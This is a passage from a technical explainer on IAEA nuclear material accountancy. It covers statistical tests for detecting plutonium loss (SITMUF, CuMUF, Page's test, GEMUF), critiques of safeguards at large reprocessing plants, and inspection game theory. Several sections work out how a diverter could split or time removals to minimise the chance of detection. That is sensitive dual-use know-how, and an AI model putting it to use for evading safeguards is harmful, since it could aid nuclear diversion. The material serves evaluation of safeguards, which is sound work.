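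The operator can choose how to spread the loss. Taking half the plutonium from eight cans instead of all of it from four would reduce the chance that a sample contains no tampered can from 28 to 5 percent, but each tampered can would be harder to recognize as defective. In a store with 2,000 such cans, the operator could get 8 kg by taking 4 grams from each. Every can in the sample would then be short, but the 0.2 percent shortfall would be smaller than the errors the IAEA expects when it measures such cans by neutron counting. The agency therefore distinguishes gross, partial and bias defects, depending on how much of an item's content is missing, and divides its sample among methods, some quick and others precise.

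### A significant difference and an important one

A difference is statistically significant if measurement error alone would rarely produce one so large, but the amount may still be too small to matter. If a laboratory with a sigma of 20 grams comes up 100 grams short, the difference is highly significant, at five sigma, but it is one-eightieth of a significant quantity and could be the result of a wrong label.

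A very large plant can have the opposite problem. If its sigma is 75 kg, a shortfall of 100 kg is only 1.3 sigma and raises no alarm, although it is more than 12 significant quantities. The lack of an alarm doesn't show that the plutonium is there, because two sigma on either side of the result gives a range from −50 to 250 kg, which includes both zero and enough plutonium for about 30 bombs.

Lyman describes two cases that show how hard real figures are to interpret. In 2005, an audit at Sellafield in the UK reported 29.6 kg of plutonium as unaccounted for. The operator, BNFL, replied that the figure did not mean anyone had removed material and that its methods were internationally recognized. An outsider who doesn't know the sigma can't judge whether this reply was convincing. At Cadarache in France, Euratom called the MUF it found in 2002 unacceptable. Euratom took about two years to accept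 the explanation, which involved poorly defined old material and disagreements between inspectors' and operators' measurements.

### Miller's criticism

In 1990, Marvin Miller, a physicist at MIT, asked in a paper whether IAEA safeguards on bulk-handling plants were effective. He concluded that accountancy could not meet the goal of detecting one significant quantity at large plutonium plants. Lyman, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, renewed the criticism in 2005 and again in Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*

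Miller's example was the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in Japan, with a planned capacity of 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. His formula is the one-period test from the previous section:

**E = 3.29 × δ × A**

Here A is the plutonium throughput between inventories, δ is the relative uncertainty of the balance, and E is the loss that the test detects with 95 percent probability at a 5 percent false alarm rate. With one inventory a year and the IAEA's standard uncertainty of 1 percent, Miller calculated that E was 246 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities. This implies an annual throughput of about 7,500 kg and a sigma of about 75 kg.

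The alarm threshold is 123 kg, so Lyman isn't quite right to describe the 246 kg as the amount that has to be missing before one can conclude with 95 percent certainty that there was a diversion. Even with this lower threshold, a loss of 8 kg has only about a 6 percent chance of raising an alarm, compared with 5 percent when nothing is missing.

For a time, the IAEA used E as a more modest standard, which it called the "accountancy verification goal". Its revised criteria of 1991 no longer included the term. Lyman suggests that dropping it may have served to hide how poorly accountancy performed.

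The 1 percent figure may be too pessimistic today. Kuperman and colleagues infer that measurement had not improved between 1990 and 2001 because the IAEA's figure was the same in both years. This is weak evidence, because the IAEA has not changed the figure since the 1970s. The agency's 2022 target values for individual measurements are much lower. If a plant of this size met them, its yearly biases in receipts and shipments would combine to about 0.34 percent of throughput. The table uses that figure and leaves out random errors and errors in the stocks, which favors the plant.

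| Assumption for a throughput of 7,500 kg | Sigma (kg) | Loss caught 95% of the time (kg) | Chance of catching 8 kg |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% uncertainty, as Miller assumed | 75 | 246 | 6% |
| 2022 target values, biases last all year | 25 | 83 | 9% |
| 2022 target values, new independent biases every month | 7 | 24 | 30% |
| What the goal requires | 2.4 | 8 | 95% |

Better instruments reduce Miller's 246 kg by two thirds or more, but his conclusion still holds. The uncertainty would have to fall to about 0.03 percent of throughput for an annual balance to meet the goal.

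Lyman also argued that the public had come to tolerate more false alarms since the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example at airports, and that safeguards should allow more too. Kuperman and colleagues are more cautious, because operators who get too many alarms may ignore them or switch the system off. At a plant of this size, even with a sigma of 25 kg, a threshold low enough to catch half of all 8 kg losses would produce a false alarm in more than a third of all years without a loss. If a state is accused every few years, both the state and everyone else will stop taking the accusations seriously.

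### Seals, cameras and tank levels

The IAEA doesn't rely on the balance alone but also uses containment and surveillance. Containment means walls, containers and other structures that prevent anyone from reaching the material unnoticed, and surveillance means observation by inspectors or instruments. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container since the last visit. Some seals contain a fiber-optic loop and log every opening electronically. If the seal on a vault is intact and the cameras recorded no entry, inspectors have less need to measure its contents again, and the error of a new measurement doesn't matter.

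Process monitoring extends this idea to moving material. Instruments record the level and other properties of the solution in a tank, and inspectors compare the readings with the transfers that the operator declared. They can detect an unexplained drop of several percent in one tank even if the same amount would be too small to detect in the annual balance, because the measurement error for one tank is much smaller than the error for 7,500 kg of throughput.

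*Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) describes an early version at a small reprocessing plant in Karlsruhe, Germany, which produced about 300 kg of plutonium a year. Inspectors copied readings by hand from the paper charts of 25 tanks. Several times, these readings resolved a discrepancy or confirmed the operator's declarations. The charts belonged to the operator, so they weren't independent evidence, but a forger would have had to falsify many of them consistently. The inspectors' presence also revealed that the operator was filtering samples before analysis, so the plutonium in undissolved fuel particles wasn't being measured.

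Ehinger and Johnson call Rokkasho the greatest challenge the IAEA had faced in safeguards. The agency and the operator combined frequent balances there with automated monitoring of solutions, authenticated sampling and an on-site laboratory. Earlier plants had shown that inspectors had to be involved during design, because such equipment is hard to add later. But Ehinger and Johnson wrote of "anticipated success", and the plant had still not begun commercial operation in 2014. Rokkasho is therefore good evidence that such a system can be built, but not that it can detect a diversion over years at full throughput.

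These measures work best against an abrupt diversion. Someone who takes 8 kg from a monitored tank in one night has to falsify the level readings, get past the cameras and hide the gap from the inspector's own measurements. A slow diversion is harder to detect, because 8 kg spread over 200 working days is 40 grams a day, about 0.1 percent of what flows through the plant, and tank readings have errors and biases. Kuperman and colleagues add that cameras and seals can't cover many parts of a reprocessing plant, because there are too many pipes, valves and pumps.

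A broken seal doesn't prove that anything is missing, and the IAEA states that such cases ultimately have to be resolved by verifying the material itself. This means a new measurement for a sealed can, but it may mean a new balance for a large process area. That balance would have the same sigma that the seals and cameras were supposed to make less important.

The leak at Thorp, a reprocessing plant at Sellafield, shows that accountancy can also reveal a problem when other systems fail. According to Lyman, a broken pipe released solution with about 190 kg of plutonium inside the plant, and several of the safety instruments that might have revealed the leak were malfunctioning. The first sign came in March 2005, when accountants noticed that the amounts of plutonium shipped and received no longer matched. By then the leak had lasted about eight months, although BNFL and Euratom officials had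 described the plant's near-real-time accountancy as fully operational in 2001.

Miller and Lyman are right that an annual balance at a plant like Rokkasho can't detect the loss of 8 kg with any useful probability. The reply shows that a state would probably have to defeat several independent measures to take that much, which is a good reason to expect deterrence. But nobody has estimated a detection probability for the combined system that could be compared with the 95 percent goal, and the reply's argument is least convincing for small removals over a long time.

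## Which tests detect a loss spread over many periods?

A diverter who removes plutonium in 40 small portions may never push a single balance past its threshold. An inspector can instead test the balances as a series, because a long run of small shortfalls is harder to attribute to chance than a single one. One purpose of near-real-time accountancy is to provide the many balances this requires. The operator closes a balance every few days or weeks without stopping the plant. However, the balances in the series aren't independent, and a test that assumes they are will give misleading results.

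### Why successive differences are correlated

One period's closing stock is the next period's opening stock, so an error in measuring it pushes the two periods' differences in opposite directions, which makes neighboring differences negatively correlated. Biases in measuring receipts and shipments create positive correlations, even between distant periods. For example, an instrument that overstates receipts all year raises every difference that year.

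Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg (1985), in *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material*, calculated both effects for a model reprocessing plant. Their study came from the nuclear research center in Karlsruhe. The plant processes 1,000 tonnes of spent fuel a year, containing 10 tonnes of plutonium, and closes a balance every five working days. Its inventory difference for one period has three sources of variance:

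| Source | Variance (kg²) |
| --- | --- |
| Opening and closing stock, 4.48 each | 8.95 |
| Random error of transfers | 0.46 |
| Bias of transfers | 6.61 |
| Whole balance | 16.02 |

Sigma is therefore 4 kg. Two neighboring periods share the transfer bias and one stock measurement, which enters with opposite signs, so their covariance is 6.61 − 4.48 = 2.13 kg² and their correlation is 0.13. Periods further apart share only the bias, so their correlation is 0.41.

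Because of the bias, the total of the differences over 60 periods has a standard deviation of 154 kg. It would be 21 kg if the operator recalibrated every instrument after each period.

### SITMUF

To remove the correlation, statisticians use the earlier differences to calculate the expected value of each new one, then subtract it. The remainder is the independent transformed MUF (ITMUF). Dividing it by its standard deviation gives the standardized ITMUF (SITMUF), a series of independent values with a standard deviation of one and, if nothing is missing, a mean of zero.

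For normally distributed differences, the expected value has an explicit formula. Let m be the list of earlier differences, Σ their covariance matrix, c their covariances with the new difference and v the variance of the new difference. Then

**SITMUF = (new MUF − cᵀΣ⁻¹m) / √(v − cᵀΣ⁻¹c)**

The documentation from Sandia National Laboratories omits the square root and so divides by a variance.

In a two-period example, each stock measurement has an error variance of 4 kg², the transfers add a random variance of 1 kg² per period, and there are no biases. Each difference then has a variance of 9 kg², and the covariance between the two is −4 kg². The first difference is 3 kg and the second is 1 kg. Taken alone, the second is only a third of its standard deviation. But part of the first shortfall probably came from an understated closing stock, which would make the second difference negative.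 Given the first difference, the expected value of the second is −4/9 × 3 = −1.33 kg, so the observed value is 2.33 kg higher than expected. The remaining variance is 9 − 16/9 = 7.22 kg², which gives a standard deviation of 2.69 kg and a SITMUF of 2.33/2.69 = 0.87.

The Cholesky decomposition, which Sandia's software uses, gives the same numbers. It writes the covariance matrix Σ of the whole series as CCᵀ, where C is a lower triangular matrix. Multiplying the list of differences by C⁻¹ gives all the SITMUF values at once. In the example, the rows of C are (3, 0) and (−1.33, 2.69), so the first SITMUF value is 3 ÷ 3 = 1 and the second is (1 + 1.33 × 1) ÷ 2.69 = 0.87.

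Avenhaus and colleagues trace the idea to K. B. Stewart, who in 1958 was looking for the best estimate of a new period's opening stock. The operator has two estimates, the book figure and the measured figure, and Stewart averaged them, giving more weight to the more precise one. In the example, the book figure has a variance of 5 kg² and the measured figure 4 kg², so the book figure gets a weight of 4/9. This raises the opening stock by 1.33 kg and the second difference to 2.33 kg, which equals the surprise calculated above. Unlike the general formula, Stewart's shortcut works only if transfers in different periods share no bias.

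SITMUF's alarm thresholds depend only on the length of the series, so the inspector doesn't have to simulate every plant separately. But the covariance matrix has to be right. In *Present and Future Aspects of PROSA*, a paper on an evaluation program from Karlsruhe, Beedgen (1987) simulated a plant whose input measurements had random and systematic errors of 1 percent, but entered the errors in the program as 0.3 percent. The program signaled a loss although nothing was missing. With the correct error figure, the alarms disappeared.

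### Adding up the raw differences

The simplest test of a series uses the cumulative MUF, or CuMUF, which is the sum of all inventory differences since the start. The intermediate stocks cancel out, so CuMUF is the balance for the whole period since the first inventory. It is also an unbiased estimate of how much has gone missing so far, which helps an inspector explain an alarm.

If an inspector tests CuMUF only at the end of the year, the test's power depends on the total loss and not on its timing. This is the best possible test against the pattern of loss that is hardest to detect. But the alarm may come months after the plutonium has left, so in the sequential version the inspector compares CuMUF with a threshold after every period. These thresholds have to be higher than for a single test, because each comparison is another opportunity for a false alarm.

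CuMUF is poor at detecting late losses, as Sandia National Laboratories' *CuMUF* notes. The sum includes the measurement errors of every earlier period, so its standard deviation grows and a new loss of the same size becomes harder to detect. In Beedgen's example, a plant loses 30 kg in the last of 23 periods, and CuMUF has only about an 11 percent chance of detecting the loss.

### Page's test by hand

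Page's test discards old evidence that doesn't point to a loss. It uses a running score P, which starts at zero. After each period, the inspector adds the new value y, subtracts a fixed allowance k, and resets the score to zero if it has become negative:

**P = max(previous P + y − k, 0)**

The test signals when P exceeds a threshold h. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954, and it is widely used in industrial quality control under the name CUSUM, for cumulative sum. Sandia National Laboratories' *Page's trend test* describes the version for nuclear material, which usually takes SITMUF values as its input. This test is different from E. B. Page's trend test, which is based on ranks.

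Here is the test for a made-up series of eight SITMUF values, with k = 0.5 and a threshold of 4:

| Period | y | Previous P + y − 0.5 | New P |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | −0.4 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 7 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 1.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

The test signals in the eighth period. An inspector who tested each value separately would have had no alarm, because the largest value is 1.8 and the limit for each test is 2.49. That limit gives each test a false alarm probability of 0.64 percent, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in eight tests at 5 percent.

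The table also gives a rough idea of when the loss began. The score was last zero in period 3, so all the evidence for a loss comes from period 4 onward.

### Choosing k and the threshold

The allowance k depends on the size of loss the inspector wants to detect. Suppose a loss raises the mean of the SITMUF values from 0 to μ. For each value y, the log-likelihood ratio of mean μ to mean 0 is μ(y − μ/2). Setting k to μ/2 therefore makes the running score proportional to the accumulated evidence for a loss of that size. With k = 0.5, the test is designed for a loss that raises the mean by one standard deviation in each period.

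The threshold controls false alarms. On an endless series, Page's test will eventually signal even if nothing is missing, so inspectors can't set the threshold by choosing a total false alarm probability. They can instead specify the average run length, which is the average number of periods until a signal, or end the series after a fixed number of periods and find the threshold by simulation.

The table compares three settings that each average about 340 periods between false alarms, or 28 years of monthly balances. It shows the average number of periods from the start of a loss to the signal, if the score was at zero when the loss began. The figures come from a standard approximation for independent, normally distributed values.

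| Shift in the mean (standard deviations per period) | k = 0.25, h = 6.5 | k = 0.5, h = 4 | k = 1, h = 2.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 23 | 27 | 44 |
| 1 | 9 | 8 | 11 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

A small k is better for slow losses and a large k for abrupt ones, but the differences are modest unless k is badly matched to the loss. Sandia's software sets k to 0.5 by default. Its documentation mentions running two Page's tests on the same series, one for each kind of loss. Either test can raise a false alarm, so each would need a higher threshold than if it were used alone.

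### The power-one test and GEMUF

The power-one test also adds up SITMUF values, but it never resets the sum and has no allowance. Its threshold rises with time instead. After i periods, it is

**√((i + m)(−2 ln α + ln(1 + i/m)))**

where α is the false alarm probability and m is a positive number that determines how the false alarms are distributed over time. The threshold rises just fast enough to keep the total false alarm probability below α forever. A constant upward shift in the values grows in proportion to i and eventually overtakes any such threshold, so the test detects it with probability one, which explains the name. In the worked series, the sum after eight periods is 7.8. With α = 5 percent and m = 1, the threshold is 8.6, so the test doesn't signal yet.

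GEMUF starts from a different idea. If inspectors knew the exact pattern of a loss in advance, they could use the Neyman-Pearson test, which has the highest detection probability possible for that pattern. Its statistic is MᵀΣ⁻¹MUF, where M lists the loss in each period. Nobody knows M, so GEMUF (from the German *geschätzt*, "estimated") estimates it from the data. The simplest estimate of the loss in a period is that period's own difference, which gives

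**GEMUF = MUFᵀΣ⁻¹MUF**

This equals the sum of the squared SITMUF values. Squaring gives large individual values a lot of weight, so the test responds well to abrupt losses, but many small shifts add little to the sum. For the worked series, the sum is 11.4. With no loss, the sum of eight squared values would average 8, and the threshold for even a single test at the 5 percent level is 15.5.

Seifert (1987), in *Der GEMUF-Test und Fragen zur Near-Real-Time-Accountancy*, tried to correct this weakness by smoothing the estimate. Seifert's preferred version estimates the loss in each period from five neighboring differences and gives the middle one triple weight. Smoothing reduces noise but blurs a loss that happened in a single period.

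### The Karlsruhe comparison

Avenhaus and colleagues tested several of these methods on their model plant over 60 balances, or 300 working days. Nobody recalibrated an instrument during that time, and the operator reported its figures honestly. Each test had a total false alarm probability of 5 percent. The study included nine patterns of loss, along with the hardest pattern to detect, which is close to an equal loss in every period.

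The table gives detection probabilities in percent. "Raw CUSUM" is a one-sided Page's test on the untransformed differences, with k = 0. "SITMUF CUSUM" is a two-sided Page's test on transformed values, so it can detect both upward and downward shifts. The Neyman-Pearson column gives the theoretical maximum for an inspector who knows the loss pattern.

| Loss | Neyman-Pearson | CuMUF | Raw CUSUM | SITMUF CUSUM | Power-one |
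| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 kg, evenly over periods 1–40 | 99.9 | 11.7 | 9.4 | 99.8 | 79.2 |
| 50 kg, evenly over periods 21–60 | 99.9 | 6.0 | 9.4 | 99.9 | 99.4 |
| 50 kg, in periods 10–15 and 35–40 | 99.9 | 9.4 | 9.4 | 99.9 | 97.9 |
| 50 kg, every fifth period from 11 to 46 | 99.9 | 6.4 | 9.4 | 94.5 | 81.3 |
| 50 kg, worst-case pattern over all 60 | 9.3 | 8.5 | 9.3 | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| 500 kg, worst-case pattern over all 60 | 94.5 | 90.3 | 94.4 | 26.4 | 49.6 |

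In the first four rows, the tests on transformed values detect most losses, while the tests on raw differences detect them only slightly more often than they raise false alarms. In the last two rows, the tests on raw differences do better. With 500 kg missing, which is more than 60 significant quantities, the raw CUSUM detects the loss 94 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for the SITMUF version.

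### Why the order reverses

A constant loss that starts in the first period looks exactly like a constant bias, because each raises every difference by the same amount. The transformation predicts each new difference from the earlier ones, so it removes whatever they have in common, whether the cause is an instrument that reads high or a steady theft.

The effect is easy to calculate if one ignores the link through shared stocks. Suppose each difference has an independent error with variance v, and all of them share a bias with variance b². Of a constant loss, the share that remains in the i-th transformed value, before standardization, is

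**v / (v + (i − 1)b²)**

For the Karlsruhe plant, b² is 6.6 kg² and v is the other 9.4 kg². The first value contains all of that period's loss, the second 59 percent, the eleventh 12 percent and the forty-first 3 percent. The remaining signal is concentrated in the first few periods, but the threshold has to be high enough to prevent false alarms over all 60. The power-one test also loses its guarantee, because the shift in the values fades instead of staying constant.

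If the loss begins in period 21, the first 20 differences establish the plant's usual level, which makes the increase noticeable. For such a loss, the SITMUF version of Page's test signaled at period 31.5 on average, about ten periods after the loss began.

The loss over periods 1 to 40 fits this explanation, even though it starts at once and the test detects it 99.8 percent of the time. The average signal came at period 49.5, well after the loss had ended. For 40 periods, the test treated the loss as part of the bias. When the diverter stopped, the differences fell below the level predicted from earlier periods, and the downward half of the two-sided test detected this drop. A diverter who continued to take 1.25 kg per period wouldn't have caused it. A detection probability of 99.8 percent is therefore misleading if the aim is to prevent the plutonium from being turned into a weapon.

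A test on the raw sum does not separate the loss from the bias, so it signals only when the total is larger than the bias could plausibly explain. In this plant, with a standard deviation of 154 kg, a loss must be about 508 kg to be detected with 95 percent probability. If the operator recalibrated after every period, and each calibration had a new, independent error, a loss of 68 kg would be enough. Choosing a different test cannot replace recalibration, because even the best test detects a worst-case loss of 50 kg only 9 percent of the time (Neyman-Pearson column).

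Avenhaus and colleagues recommend running two tests together, one on the sum of the raw differences and one on the transformed values. To keep the total false alarm probability at 5 percent, the inspector could set each test's at 2.5 percent. They advise against using every available test at once, because the inspector could no longer control the rate of false alarms.

### Later comparisons

Seifert used the same model plant but divided the 300 days into 20 balances of 15 days. The comparison included smoothed GEMUF and a "corrected" Page's test from an Australian study, which uses the raw differences and checks every possible starting date for a constant loss. The first row of the table averages ten loss patterns, nine with a loss of 40 kg and one with 100 kg spread evenly over all 20 periods.

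| Loss | CuMUF | Power-one | Page on SITMUF | Corrected Page | Smoothed GEMUF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of ten patterns | 16% | 55% | 66% | 63% | 81% |
| 300 kg, evenly over all 20 periods | 96% | 62% | 44% | 73% | 83% |
| 40 kg net, losses and gains alternating from the start | 23% | 6% | 8% | 10% | 53% |

The second row shows the same reversal, but it affects GEMUF much less than Page's test. The percentages aren't directly comparable with those from 1985. Seifert's variances imply a standard deviation of about 89 kg for the whole 300 days instead of 154 kg, so this plant has smaller biases.

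GEMUF's lead also needs some caution, because Seifert developed the test and picked the smoothed version from five candidates for doing well on these same patterns. An average over ten patterns also depends on which patterns are included. Still, the result fits with Beedgen's example of the 30 kg loss in the final period, which GEMUF detected in a simulated series and CuMUF missed. Beedgen had also found that the power-one test added little to Page's test, because their statistics are similar, and planned to replace the power-one test with GEMUF in the Karlsruhe program.

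Outside Karlsruhe, Page's test on SITMUF became the more common choice. Burr, Hamada and colleagues (2015), in *Hybrid Statistical Testing for Nuclear Material Accounting Data and/or Process Monitoring Data*, call it arguably the most versatile test. They compared it with a single annual balance for a diverter who splits a loss across two balance years. The loss is 3.3 times the annual sigma, which an annual test would detect 95 percent of the time if it all fell within one year. The diverter spreads it evenly over months 7 to 18, so half falls in each year. Each annual test then has a 50 percent chance of detecting its half, and the probability that at least one does drops to 75 percent.

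Page's test on monthly balances has no year-end, so it avoids this gap. With one false alarm every 20 years on average, it also detected an abrupt loss of 1.65 annual sigmas, all occurring in a single month, 96 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the annual test.

For the loss over months 7 to 18, the paper gives the detection probability of Page's test as 79 percent in one passage and 89 percent in another. Burr and colleagues recommend a hybrid that combines Page's test with an annual test. The hybrid reached 88 percent, so it is better than Page's test alone for this loss only if the 79 percent figure is correct. A moving 12-month sum, known as a scan statistic, reached 95 percent, but only because its window matched the length of the loss.

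The scenario also favors Page's test. If monthly values are independent, the loss shifts their mean by about 0.95 standard deviations, almost exactly the shift that k = 0.5 is designed to detect. The calculation also assumes that the shift stays constant throughout the loss. At a plant with persistent biases, the shift would fade from month to month, as it did in the Karlsruhe model.

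## When would a diverter take the material?

No test in the Karlsruhe comparison was best against every pattern of loss. A diverter who knows the inspector's test can choose the pattern it detects worst, and an inspector who expects this can choose the test with that in mind. Each side's best choice depends on the other's, so this is a problem for game theory.

### The best guaranteed test

Suppose the inspector fixes a false alarm probability α and chooses a test for a series of n inventory differences. The diverter knows the test, wants a total of M kilograms, and splits it over the n periods to minimize the chance of detection. The inspector wants that minimum to be as high as possible.

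Avenhaus and Jaech (1981), in *On Subdividing Material Balances in Time and/or Space*, found that the inspector should add up all n differences and compare the total with a single threshold. This is a single CuMUF test at the end of the series, which ignores every inventory between the first and the last. For any split of the loss, the test has the same detection probability:

**Guaranteed detection probability = Φ(M/√(e′Σe) − U)**

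Σ is the covariance matrix of the differences, with their variances on the diagonal and their covariances elsewhere. e is a column of n ones and e′ is the same column written as a row, so e′Σe is the sum of all entries in Σ, which is the variance of the total. U is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α, for example 1.645 for 5 percent, and Φ is again the share of the standard normal distribution below a given value. The formula is the same as for the one-period test, with the standard deviation of the total in place of sigma-MUF.

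The diverter's best reply is to split the loss as follows:

**Worst-case losses = M × Σe / (e′Σe)**

Σe lists the covariance between each period's difference and the total. Each period's share of the loss therefore equals its share of the total's variance.

Neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. If the inspector tests the sum, the diverter gains nothing by splitting M differently, because every split raises the sum by M. If the diverter uses the worst-case pattern, the inspector's best test is the Neyman-Pearson test for that pattern. The worst-case losses contain Σ, which cancels the Σ⁻¹ in that test's statistic and leaves a multiple of the sum.

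If measurement error alone made the total 10 kg too high, each period would on average contribute in proportion to its covariance with the total. The diverter takes material in the same proportions, so once the inspector knows the total, the individual differences contain no further evidence of whether anyone took material.

At the Karlsruhe model plant, a diverter who wanted 50 kg over 60 periods would take 0.84 kg in the first and last periods and 0.83 kg in each of the others. The first and last amounts are slightly larger because the errors in the first opening stock and the last closing stock don't cancel.

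### Two equal periods

Suppose two differences are independent and each has a standard deviation of 4 kg. Σ then has 16 in both diagonal positions and zeros elsewhere, so e′Σe is 32 and the total has a standard deviation of 5.66 kg. In the worst-case pattern, the diverter takes half the material in each period. For a loss of 16 kg and a false alarm probability of 5 percent, the guaranteed detection probability is Φ(16/5.66 − 1.645), or 88 percent.

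The table compares this with two other tests that have the same overall false alarm probability.

| Test | 8 kg in each period | 16 kg in period 1 | 16 kg in period 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of both differences, threshold 9.3 kg | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Each difference separately, threshold 7.8 kg | 77% | 98% | 98% |
| Second difference only, threshold 6.6 kg | 64% | 5% | 99% |

A diverter who knows which test is in use will choose the timing with the lowest detection probability in that test's row, which is 88, 77 or 5 percent depending on the test. The sum has the highest of these minimums, although it is the weakest of the three tests if all 16 kg disappear in period 2.

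### What the theorem leaves out

The last column shows how much detection probability the inspector gives up by preparing for the worst case. If the inspector knew that the whole loss would come in period 2, testing that period alone would raise the detection probability from 88 to 99 percent. Testing the inventory differences separately would detect any abrupt loss almost as often, even if the inspector didn't know when it would occur.

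The theorem also doesn't account for when the alarm comes. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) cites the IAEA's conversion times, estimates of how long it takes to turn material into the metal parts of a weapon. They range from seven days for plutonium metal to a year for low enriched uranium. If somebody takes plutonium metal in January, an alarm from the annual total in December comes far too late.

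Testing the running total after every period can give an earlier alarm, but it lowers the overall chance of detection. Avenhaus and colleagues calculated this reduction for two successive five-day balances at the Karlsruhe plant and a loss of 19.9 kg. A single test of the sum detects this loss 95 percent of the time. Adding a test after the first balance lowers the chance of detection to 94 percent if the diverter splits the loss evenly and 93 percent if all of it comes in the second period. The extra test therefore lowers detection by only one or two percentage points, and it could give an alarm five days earlier. Even with 60 balances, testing the running total stayed within 10 percentage points of the highest chance of detection that any test could guarantee.

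Still, an inspector who cares only about the guarantee shouldn't accept even this tradeoff. Avenhaus and colleagues showed that the thresholds with the best guarantee assign the whole false alarm probability to the final test, so the early tests never signal. This holds at least for losses that the final test would detect half the time or more.

The alternative of minimizing the expected time until detection only makes sense if detection is eventually certain, which requires an endless series of balances. Over such a series, the inspector has to limit the average time between false alarms, as in Page's test, instead of their total probability. Avenhaus and colleagues wrote in 1985 that this problem had no solution comparable to the Neyman-Pearson test. They also pointed out that a safeguards authority has to state at regular intervals whether material is missing, which fits poorly with a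 test that never ends.

An alarm from the sum also does not show when or where the loss occurred. The theorem applies to space as well as time. If the operator divides a plant into several areas, the transfers between them cancel out of the sum, as the intermediate stocks do. According to Sandia National Laboratories, the main benefit of smaller areas and shorter periods is that they help locate a loss, and the drawback is a lower probability of detecting protracted losses. However, the extra balances lower that probability only if the inspector uses part of the false alarm probability for separate tests instead of testing only the sum.

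Sandia reports that Avenhaus and Jaech considered only random errors, and that Burr and Hamada later showed that systematic errors don't change the conclusion. This makes sense, because the argument above works for any covariance matrix, including one that includes shared biases. But biases can make the guarantee very weak, as they do at the Karlsruhe plant.

### When to inspect

So far the inspector has had a measured balance for every period. Inspectors can make fewer site visits than that, so they also have to decide when to go. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, studied an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of events, such as seismic signals under a nuclear test ban. Avenhaus and Krieger call it the earliest known inspection game over time.

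The smallest version has two periods and one inspection. The operator may commit one violation and can see whether the inspector has come. An inspection always catches a violation in the same period. The inspector scores +1 for catching a violation, −1 for missing one and 0 if there is none.

| | Operator violates in period 1 | Operator waits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspect in period 1 | +1 | −1 |
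| Save the inspection for period 2 | −1 | 0 |

The right-hand column includes what happens in period 2. If the inspector has already used the inspection, the operator can safely violate then. If the inspection is still available, the operator expects it and does not violate.

Let p be the probability of inspecting in period 1. An immediate violation gives the inspector an average score of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, and waiting gives −p. The operator will choose whichever is lower, so the inspector does best by making the two scores equal. They are equal at p = 1/3, where the average score, called the value of the game, is −1/3. By the same reasoning, the operator should violate in period 1 with probability 1/3. The inspector then catches a violation with probability 1/9 and misses one with probability 4/9, and no violation occurs with probability 4/9.

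The inspector should go early less than half the time because an early visit shows the operator that period 2 is safe for diversion. If the operator couldn't see the visit, the inspector could choose the period by coin toss and raise the value to 0. A fixed date that the operator knows would give a value of −1.

Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, gives a general solution. With the same scores, n periods, m inspections and one possible violation, the value is

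**−C(n − 1, m) / [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)]**

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m periods out of n. For 12 months, three inspections give a value of −0.55 and six give −0.18.

Von Stengel's model also allows repeated thefts of nuclear material, with the largest reward for the theft that completes a bomb's worth. The inspector doesn't learn about thefts in periods without an inspection. But the best inspection probabilities don't depend on how many thefts have succeeded or how many the operator still plans, as long as the penalty for each theft is proportional to the reward it would have brought.

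### Detection time, false alarms and deterrence

In Dresher's game a violation either succeeds or fails, and the delay before anyone discovers it doesn't matter. Later models by Avenhaus, Morton Canty and Thomas Krieger include that delay, along with inspectors' mistakes and the operator's option of staying honest.

Avenhaus and Krieger analyze a year with one interim inspection, after the first, second or third quarter, and a complete inventory at the end that always reveals a violation. The operator chooses the starting date in advance and wants the violation to go undetected for as long as possible. The inspector does best to inspect after the first quarter with probability 1/3, after the second with probability 1/2 and after the third with probability 1/6. The expected detection time is then 11/6 quarters, or five and a half months, whether the violation begins at the start of the year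 or right after the first or second quarter. If the interim inspection were always at midyear, a violation could go undetected for six months.

If the operator can watch for the inspection before deciding when to start, the best expected detection time rises to six months. A fixed midyear visit gives the same result, so a surprise inspection no longer helps. In Dresher's game, by contrast, the inspector must randomize even though the operator is watching.

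Inspections can also miss a violation. Avenhaus and Krieger apply the model to a store of 100 sealed casks of spent fuel, in which an operator needs to break only one seal to get a significant quantity of plutonium. To keep the expected detection time at six months if the operator plans in advance, inspectors have to check 84 seals in one interim visit, 50 in each of two visits, or 46 in each of three. One visit needs the fewest checks in total, but at five minutes per seal it takes seven hours, and inspectors may have only two or three hours in the store on a one-day visit. Even 46 seals take almost four hours. Avenhaus and Krieger acknowledge that the IAEA doesn't plan its visits this way, because the international community agrees on their frequency and procedures.

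The models account for deterrence by including the operator's gains and losses. Suppose the operator gains d for every quarter a violation goes undetected and faces a penalty of b when inspectors find it. The operator will stay honest if the expected detection time is less than b/d. With one interim inspection and an operator who plans in advance, the penalty must therefore exceed the gain from 11/6 quarters. The inspector can use the same random schedule whether or not the penalty is high enough, which is useful because outsiders can rarely estimate b and d well.

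In the two-period Dresher game, no penalty reduces the operator's expected profit to zero, because the operator can wait until the inspector has used the only inspection. A penalty ten times the gain from an undetected violation lowers that profit from 1/3 to 1/12 of the gain.

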